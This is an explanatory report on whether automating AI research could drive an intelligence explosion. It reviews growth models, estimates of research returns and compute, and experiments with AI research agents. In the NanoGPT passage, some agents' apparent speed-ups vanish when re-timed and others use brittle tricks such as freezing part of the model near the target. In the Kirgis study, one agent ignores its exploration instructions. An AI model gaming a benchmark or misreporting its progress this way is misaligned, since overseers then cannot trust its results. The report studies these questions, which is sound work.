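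| Share of work that only people can do | σ = 1/3 | σ ≈ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 89-fold | 36,000-fold |
| 10 per cent | 32-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 25 per cent | 8-fold | 128-fold |

They consider elasticities near 0.7 realistic and cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87. But those estimates describe how easily capital replaces labour, which partly reflects firms switching tasks from people to machines. The elasticity between the tasks themselves is probably lower, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Nobody has measured either elasticity in an economy where one input was a thousand times as abundant as the other.

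In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output could rise 27-fold even at σ = 0.3 if only a tenth of the work stayed human. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 2.7-fold rise for the same case. The tenfold difference arises because Erdil and Besiroglu assume everyone can move into the human-only tenth of the economy. Some displaced programmers would make good nurses or teachers, but probably not all, and retraining takes years. The true figure should lie somewhere between the two estimates.

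A 27-fold rise is explosive only if it happens quickly. Over 12 or 13 years, it means growth of about 30 per cent a year, but over 60 years it means less than 6 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible delay between the first noticeable economic effects of AI and full automation. They agree with Charles Jones that most of the gain arrives near the end, when machines take over the last scarce tasks. They conclude that growth will eventually become very fast even if automation proceeds steadily, whereas Jones stresses the long wait before that happens. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously each group takes weak links.

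Institutions might in any case be too slow for growth of 30 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained about 10 per cent a year and reached about 15 per cent in single years, so 30 per cent would only double the record. The Foundation replies that China started from a much lower base, and that present institutions in rich countries could not cope with such speed. It expects a temporary, possibly dramatic acceleration, while Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. The two forecasts are partly compatible, because a single year above 30 per cent would count as explosive and the Foundation mainly doubts that such a rate could last.

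## Estimates from past data on AI progress

Economists can use the history of technology to estimate some of the elasticities that the growth models leave open. This is difficult for AI, because the record is short and companies publish little about their researchers, experiments or computing power.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared progress and research effort across a range of industries, products and firms. They define research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its number of researchers, and found it falling everywhere they looked. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

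In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year for chips and about 5 per cent for crop yields, with a similar rate for the treatment of cancer and heart disease. To estimate the effective number of researchers in the American economy as a whole, they divided spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Because research productivity is defined as economic growth per researcher, it would have fallen 23-fold even if growth had stayed constant. Slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

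Automated research can sustain progress even as ideas get harder to find, provided the return to research is above one. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while the number of researchers grew by about 6.8 per cent, so the return, which is the ratio of these rates, was about 5. If the researchers had been programs whose number rose in step with chip density, progress would have accelerated, at least until factories and equipment held it back. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of the return is only 0.32.

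### Chess engines and other software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) checked how firmly the data support that figure. Their estimate for the American economy, 0.25, is close to it. But research effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974, which makes it almost impossible to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for this purpose, the 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations. They could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on growth, and they conclude that anyone who believes it did must have other reasons.

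Computer chess provides better data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program that its contributors have improved continually since 2013. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in Elo points into computing power, using the fact that a Stockfish with twice the computing time gains about 99 points. They measured research effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day on the project's testing platform. They then fitted the Jones equation, adding random fluctuations and occasional jumps. (The largest jump came in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network.)

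The estimated return for Stockfish is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a fully automated project would probably have slowed down, though a return of one is only slightly more than one standard error away. The input is the number of tests, which require computing power. AI programmers could write better proposals, but they could run more tests on the same computers only if they also made testing more efficient.

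In the chess data, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimated return of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. This method gives the right answer only when progress has settled into a steady state.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a long period. They counted the people who had published on each subject and estimated the return with Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior guess with the available data. Their prior was extremely wide and centred on one.

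| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Return to research | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

(Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding success, and efficiency here means needing fewer attempts. SAT solvers look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints.)

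All four central estimates are above one, but only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above one. The evidence for that result is weak. Its doubling time combines the usual two years for Moore's law with another paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

The number of authors is also a rough measure of effort. If the number of people who really contributed grew half as fast, the true return would be about twice as high. But researchers in these fields had more computing power for their experiments every year. If this contributed to progress, the estimates attribute too much of that progress to people.

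### The estimate for AI as a whole

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) applied the same reasoning to AI systems that could fully automate AI research. They assumed a fixed stock of chips and asked whether software efficiency had been growing faster than the number of researchers.

Estimates of how long efficiency takes to double vary by task. The estimate is 16 months for training image-recognition systems, 4 to 6 months for translation, and 25 days for the video game Dota, although the last two figures come from rougher analyses of shorter periods. On very large problems, close to half of algorithms in general had barely improved in decades, while about a quarter had taken less than a year on average to double in efficiency.

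Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models, since these are the most likely basis for automated researchers. An Epoch AI study found that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. That estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, so they considered 8 months too long. Another analysis found that the cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so they considered 3.6 months too short. They settled on a doubling time of about 6 months.

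A doubling every 6 months means efficiency quadruples each year. If research effort tripled each year, the return would be ln 4/ln 3, or 1.26. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown, and that progress would therefore accelerate after full automation. But the margin is small compared with the uncertainty, since the two ends of the range for training efficiency alone would give returns of 0.54 and 1.51.

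Their result also shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the other software estimates. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge in a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on estimates Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, probably in the same survey that produced the table above.

Eth and Davidson see the fixed amount of computing power as a major obstacle, because it limits how many experiments can run at once. But they point out that better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more experiments. Their argument works if the experiments can stay the same size, but not if each new generation of models requires larger ones.

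### Three, three and a half, or ten times a year

The return to research depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, and the three main estimates listed by Cunningham and colleagues differ widely. A 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that the computing power needed for a given result in pretraining fell to a third each year. A 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker put the yearly efficiency gain at 3.5 times for the whole development process, including the stages after pretraining. In February 2026, Ho estimated a yearly gain of 10 times for the whole process.

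The difference in scope helps explain why the lowest figure is lower than the others, but not why two estimates for the whole process differ by a factor of almost three. Much of the uncertainty arises because researchers cannot observe efficiency directly. Instead, they attribute to it whatever improvement in capability the growth of training compute does not explain. Suppose models improve in a year as much as they would have from a 15-fold increase in compute alone. If companies used five times as much compute, efficiency tripled, but if they used one and a half times as much, it rose tenfold. Companies have published little about the compute used to train models since 2024, so errors of this kind are hard to rule out.

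The next table shows how much the choice matters, assuming that research effort triples each year and progress is steady. The last two rows come from research on differences between small and large training runs.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to double | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10 times | 3.6 months | 2.1 |
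| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 6.6 months | 1.14 |
| Pretraining | 3 times | 7.6 months | 1.0 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5 times | 9.1 months | 0.83 |
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5 times | 21 months | 0.37 |

At the top of the table, full automation would easily lead to acceleration, while at the bottom progress would fade quickly.

### Gains that depend on scale

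The figures for small and large training runs come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and six co-authors. They argue that new algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. Over five years, a gain of 2.5 times a year multiplies efficiency by about 98, and a gain of 1.5 times a year by less than 8. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms therefore depends on companies also increasing their computing power.

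This matters for self-improvement because most models assume that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. In the simplest version, capability is *A* · *T*, where *T* is training compute, so doubling either has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

In the alternative model, better algorithms raise capability only while *A* is smaller than *T*. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of training compute. If *A* rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If AI researchers then raise *A* to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because the laboratory cannot train at the scale the new methods need. Under the usual assumption, capability would have risen to 100,000. Self-improvement on fixed hardware therefore stalls in the alternative model, however good the automated researchers are.

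Cunningham and colleagues think the evidence clearly refutes the simple model, but they offer a less restrictive explanation of that evidence. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their compute kept growing, which gave them a strong incentive to look for such algorithms. A company whose compute stopped growing would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. AI systems doing research could do the same. Past data can't settle whether this explanation is right, because the leading companies have never had to work for long with a fixed amount of compute.

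### Can more researchers replace more computing?

A shortage of compute also limits the experiments researchers can run to test their ideas. With better judgement, they might choose fewer experiments and learn more from each. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how far researchers can substitute judgement for experiments.

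The data consist of 27 observations, one for each company and year, with estimates of the number of employees, average pay, the rental price of computing and the amount of compute used for research. Over the decade, computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose steeply. The elasticity of substitution is inferred from how strongly compute per employee responded to the change in relative prices.

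In the baseline model, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is 2.58, so each can easily replace the other. Abundant AI labour could then make up for a fixed amount of compute, and progress would accelerate if the return to research was above one.

The other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so the relevant input is the number of such experiments a company can run. In this model, the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, doubling the number of researchers without running more experiments would produce no additional progress. Acceleration would then require ideas to become so much easier to find over time that a constant human workforce could have produced an explosion.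 Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

The two models give opposite results for the same historical data because they differ on which input became cheaper. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute halves and the largest models need eight times as much compute. A unit of compute now costs half as much, but an experiment at the largest scale costs four times as much. If the company then spends a larger share of its budget on compute, this counts as a shift towards the cheaper input in the baseline model, but as higher spending on an expensive input that the company cannot do without in the other model.

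Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data and methods:

| Data used | Elasticity, compute | Elasticity, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But when they changed how they calculated compute prices, the baseline elasticity fell to 0.89. An elasticity below one implies a cap, though in this case a high one.

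Whitfill and Wu give reasons for and against each model. The baseline model uses somewhat better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest training runs should not change the result, and doing so changes the result completely. For the other model, they had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it always equalled a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company can run is the ratio of research compute to training compute, so they in effect assumed that this number never changed. They warn that the other model's estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

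The ratio of research compute to training compute is also uncertain. The earlier estimate put final training runs at about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, which would make research compute nine times training compute instead of a third of it. An error in the ratio would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

An elasticity of exactly one, which lies between the two results, would still make acceleration much harder, because the return to research would have to exceed one divided by labour's share of research. One study found that salaries make up roughly a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share of research is also a third, the return must exceed 3. Of the software fields that Erdil and colleagues studied, only SAT solvers reach that level.

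Better evidence would have to come from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. An easier option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Is data the scarce input?

Some researchers think data is the input most likely to run short. In a 2025 essay that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers have learned to filter pretraining text, and they spend heavily on examples and exercises for the later stages of training. Researchers measure efficiency as the progress that compute does not explain, so they count gains from better data as gains from better algorithms.

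If Millidge is right, past growth in efficiency is weaker evidence of what automated researchers could achieve by thinking. Some of the gains would come from work that companies paid people to do, such as writing examples and grading answers, and some would be hard to repeat. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering to give only a one-time boost, since a developer can remove poor text from a collection only once. They also cite the opposite view, from the 2024 paper that estimated a threefold yearly gain in pretraining. That paper argues that most new algorithms get more out of each piece of data, so data need not become a bottleneck.

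AI systems can also produce training data, most easily for tasks whose answers a computer can check. A model can attempt a programming problem a thousand times, run each program against tests and keep the successful attempts as examples for the next model. This requires computing power but no human graders. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good practice environments for such training, and that AI systems could help design them.

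The method is hard to apply to work that has no reliable check. No program can quickly determine whether a business strategy was wise or whether a patient would have recovered faster under another treatment. For such tasks, developers still need human judgement or real outcomes, which arrive slowly. Data could therefore be plentiful for the narrow capabilities that drive AI research but scarce for much of the work that other employers pay for.

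### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates in a rough calculation of whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. The strength of the research loop is the product of three numbers, and it must exceed one:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at one, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They base the growth of effort on staff numbers, which grew two- to threefold a year at the leading companies, and on the world's stock of AI chips, which grew about 3.3-fold. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, the number of ECI points that models gain when compute grows by a factor of 2.7. This assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in compute.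 The findings on scale cast doubt on that assumption.

The remaining number, the response of research effort to capability, is almost unknown, so they calculated how large it would have to be: 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each additional ECI point, such as the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, must raise effective research effort by about 15 per cent.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from the time of the older model did not conclusively show that AI made programmers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold (e^(16/6.5)).

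Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak at present to sustain itself, but getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that labour is only one input to research, so research effort rises by less than staff productivity. But the effect of capability gains on researchers' productivity is probably growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

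The conclusion is sensitive to each of these points. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Fourfold rise in research effort over 16 points | 0.56 |
| Twofold rise instead of fourfold | 0.28 |
| Fourfold rise in labour only, with labour a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Efficiency has grown tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |
| Response to capability has risen steadily from zero, measured at the latest point | 1.13 |

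The third row assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and compute. The last row shows the weakness of using an average. If early models barely helped researchers and each new point helped more than the last, the latest models could already be past the threshold even though the average for the whole period is well below it.

The estimate of one for the return to research is also uncertain, because it comes from dividing one growth rate by another. That method was wrong by a factor of three for Stockfish. Research effort may have started to grow faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. If efficiency still only triples each year, faster growth in effort means a lower return. The calculation also assumes that AI researchers build on existing algorithms the same way human researchers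 do, and this can't be tested with past data.

The technology writer Ramez Naam claims that the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, which would mean a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. This is well below Cunningham and colleagues' central figure, but it fits their framework if AI has raised total research effort only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points. A fourfold gain in labour productivity would raise effort by about that much if labour is a third of research effort. The disagreement is therefore less about the strength of the feedback than about how much a productive programmer adds when computing power is scarce.

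Critics have questioned the curves that Naam fitted to past progress. Such fits are generally fragile because growth that will later fade looks much like growth that will accelerate, as in the earlier worked example. Past data also come mainly from years when people did nearly all the research, so a curve fitted to them may miss a feedback loop that has only recently begun to matter.

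## Experiments with AI systems that do AI research

Experimenters can collect new data by giving AI systems a research goal, fixed beforehand, and comparing their results with people's. These tests are small compared with the work of an AI company, but they give some idea of which research AI labour already does well and how soon its gains run out.

### Systems that improve their own machinery

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, finds better algorithms through artificial evolution. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve was applied to a kernel, a small program that does a single heavy calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini itself, and Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking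 Model of AI R&D* that AlphaEvolve made it 23 per cent faster.

Gemini's training as a whole became only 1 per cent faster, according to the Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* This figure and the kernel's own speedup imply that the kernel took up about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5 per cent.

This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, since Gemini helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models, but the feedback is weak. If 1 per cent faster training improves a model as much as 1 per cent more training compute, it adds less than a tenth of a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores a whole point above its predecessor. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to spread work across Google's data centres, which freed 0.7 per cent of the company's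 computing power, a large but one-time gain.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites the software its language model uses to read, edit and run code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system builds a branching archive of agents and keeps them according to their scores on two programming tests. The system's developers reported that its score rose from 20 to 50 per cent over 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, and from 14 to 31 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

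The improved agents had better editing tools and better ways of checking their work, but the underlying language model stayed the same. Kirgis and his co-authors also note that parts of the search process never changed. Better tools can bring out more of a model's ability, but once they bring out nearly all of it, the scores must level off. Ord expects this pattern from loops that improve only the software around a model.

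### How much of a 52-fold gain carries over

Anthropic asks every new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks, and it can rewrite and time the program any number of times. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

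The rise is large, and Claude clearly does better on this exercise than a person with one working day. But the human figure doesn't measure what a team of experts could reach in a month, so we can't say how close 52 is to the limit.

The size of a speed-up depends on how slow the program was at the start as well as on how good the programmer is, so the 52-fold speed-up in the exercise doesn't imply that Anthropic could train its next model 52 times as fast. Cunningham and Shetty mention a benchmark task on which an AI system achieved a 142-fold speed-up by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to an optimised library. Engineers who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run will usually have made such replacements already, so their code is probably much closer to its maximum speed than the program in the exercise was.

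A public contest offers a way to see how much AI systems can add to code that experts have already improved.

### What a dollar buys on NanoGPT

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) examined the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. These records reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

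METR also classified the ideas by origin. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries multiplied the speed by 6.7, techniques adapted from existing work multiplied it by another 3, and ideas invented for the contest multiplied it by only 1.6. Most of the gain therefore came from catching up with published research. An AI system that has learned the same literature may be able to do that in hours, so a 52-fold gain on a simple starting program is less surprising, and less informative about the frontier.

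Some of the 31-fold gain would also disappear at larger scale, because some of the contest's tricks work only on small models. The contest's model has 124 million parameters, while leading companies train models at least about a thousand times as large. But Muon, a method of adjusting a model's weights that came from the contest, has since helped to train some very large models.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR rates the originality of all four as shallow or moderate, though it says many recent human records look similar. One agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had overlooked for months. The records don't show how many failed attempts came before these successes or how much the computing cost.

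In a July note, METR (2026) therefore ran agents on the contest itself and counted the costs. It proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

The estimate of human labour in this comparison is rough. Two leading contributors said they had spent 142 hours on six records that together improved the speed by 9.8 per cent. From this and a language model's estimates, METR concluded that a 1 per cent speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost stayed surprisingly stable as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, but METR doubts that it would stay stable over a wider range.

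Six AI models each started from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds. They could use 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero, because all their apparent progress disappeared when METR timed their programs again. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real speed-ups of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a speed-up of about 4 per cent.

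The horizon depends strongly on how expensive human progress is:

| Assumed human cost of a 1 per cent speed-up | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

If METR has underestimated the hours people spend on ideas that fail, the agents are better value than the middle row suggests. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's. He rejected some changes as brittle, such as one that froze part of the model just before it reached the target. He described most of the agents' work as fiddling with settings, of little use for other models. He did like GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

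Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents used them wastefully. Cheaper experiments would make the same gains less expensive, but METR doubts they would make the gains much larger. METR had also tried starting from a much older record, and the models did better, but partly because they drew on later solutions from their training data. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the first results underwhelming but adds that the newest models could change that.

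### Low fruit and high fruit

If $1,000 spent on an agent buys more progress than $1,000 spent on a person, why not spend $100,000 on agents? Cunningham and Shetty answer with a model of a human and a robot picking apples. The robot is cheap and quick but can reach only the lower branches. Their equation for the share of apples still on the tree is

remaining = λ · e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ) · e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

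The apples represent possible improvements, and λ is the share of them the agent can reach. This λ is unrelated to the one in the Jones model. *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the spending on humans and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. The first term covers the low apples, which humans and agents can both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can pick.

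In an invented case, the agent can reach 30 per cent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as a human does:

| Budget | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by the human alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $3,000 | 29% | 26% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon here is about $3,400, but the company should stop paying the agent after about $1,350, because easy improvements are by then so scarce that the next dollar buys more progress from a human. A second agent of the same kind would find almost nothing that the first had missed. So even if one agent is worth a week of a researcher's time, ten agents may not be worth ten weeks. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of one week to about a month of professional work to a well-studied problem.

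Progress slowed within a week in Karpathy's Autoresearch experiment. In March 2026 he let an agent work on his code for training a small chatbot, which took just over two hours to run. In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which cut the time to 108 minutes. Five days later it was down to 99 minutes, so the savings had fallen from roughly 6 minutes a day to less than 2. Karpathy had missed these improvements himself, although he found none of them particularly novel. Cunningham and Shetty see a similar pattern in mathematics, where AI has helped solve about fifty of the open problems left by Paul Erdős while some six hundred remain.

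In the apple-picking model, progress jumps when a new generation of agents has a longer reach, then returns to the human pace. In models that treat AI as a multiplier of all research, by contrast, better AI raises the pace permanently.

Self-sustaining improvement is still possible if the agents work on AI itself, because the improvements they find make the next generation of agents more capable. Suppose that each additional unit of capability brings 0.8 units of new improvements within reach, and that each unit of improvements adds 1.5 units to the next generation's capability. The product is 1.2, so each gain in capability is larger than the last. With only 0.5 units of new improvements, the product would be 0.75 and the gains would shrink. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current capability, which no experiment has measured.

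The model also leaves out two ways agents could be more useful. Human discoveries can create new easy improvements for agents to make, as when an invention like Muon comes with settings that an agent can tune. People also use AI as an assistant, and a person working with an agent might find improvements that neither could find alone.

### More agents and more friction

In Interconnects, Lambert considers AI research at the level of companies rather than single problems. He accepts that agents can already improve a single measure, such as a model's error on held-out text, but argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. He says most of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. As a doctoral student, he saw great enthusiasm for "AutoML",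 software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed how he worked.

Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four. Some people can find useful work for 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. He expects AI systems to have the same problem if they assigned the tasks instead. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, so extra agents increasingly repeat one another. Large experiments add further friction because managers have to decide which projects get scarce computing power.

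These are an experienced developer's judgements, and Lambert does not measure how quickly the returns fall. The most careful early measurement of people working with AI found a simpler kind of friction. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, so they got about 16 per cent less done per hour, but they believed that AI had made them faster.

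The result comes from tools that are now long out of date. METR's 2026 follow-up did not produce an equally clear figure, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. If they hold back the tasks on which AI helps them most, the trial understates the benefit. METR now considers it very difficult to measure the effect accurately by experiment. Its July note cites self-reports of about a twofold productivity gain but recommends great caution. The first trial supports that caution, since its participants were wrong even about whether AI helped or hurt.

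### Two research questions without a score

All the experiments with agents described so far gave the agents a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know what happens without one. Earlier projects had sent AI-written papers to conferences, and in 2025 one of three such papers scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers often disagree. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

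Kirgis and his co-authors instead took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The other was about detecting when the inputs to a tabular-data model no longer resemble its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, separate computing credits and full web access to work on one of the questions. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the result.

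Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, apart from one software fault that the experimenters had to fix. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who gave Kirgis and colleagues predictions, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The original authors found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own.

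The agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and when the ideas failed, the agents gave them up too soon and settled for less ambitious claims. One agent was supposed to explore for about 42 hours but committed to an approach after 5. The other ruled out six approaches in 14 hours, then spent more than 100 hours on a paper arguing that no such method could work. The paper's reviewer called this conclusion a "huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

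AI reviewers that the agents could consult raised many of the objections the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and extra checks, but they never started again with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the result.

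Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found more realistic data, but it too ran weak experiments and produced nothing new.

The study was small, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way, and the original researchers had spent months on their work. Some of the lead authors are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the design. But reviewer bias wouldn't explain why an agent left its budget unspent or ignored its instructions. The experimenters have published most of the material so that others can check it.

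### Ten safety problems with a score

Results were very different when the agents had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults of language models to fix, such as deception, flattery and made-up facts. These agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They worked on each fault in groups of five for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a forum. Each method they proposed could train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

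For each fault, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five public tests. A method's score on each test was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. These scores were combined so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on any one test. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities did not count. The experimenters kept another test hidden from the agents, and on all ten faults the highest-scoring method also improved the result on that test. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

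For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, not counting the chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

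The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores overstates how good the chosen method is. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. The hidden test guards against mistaking pure luck for progress, but the comparison with the humans is still unequal.

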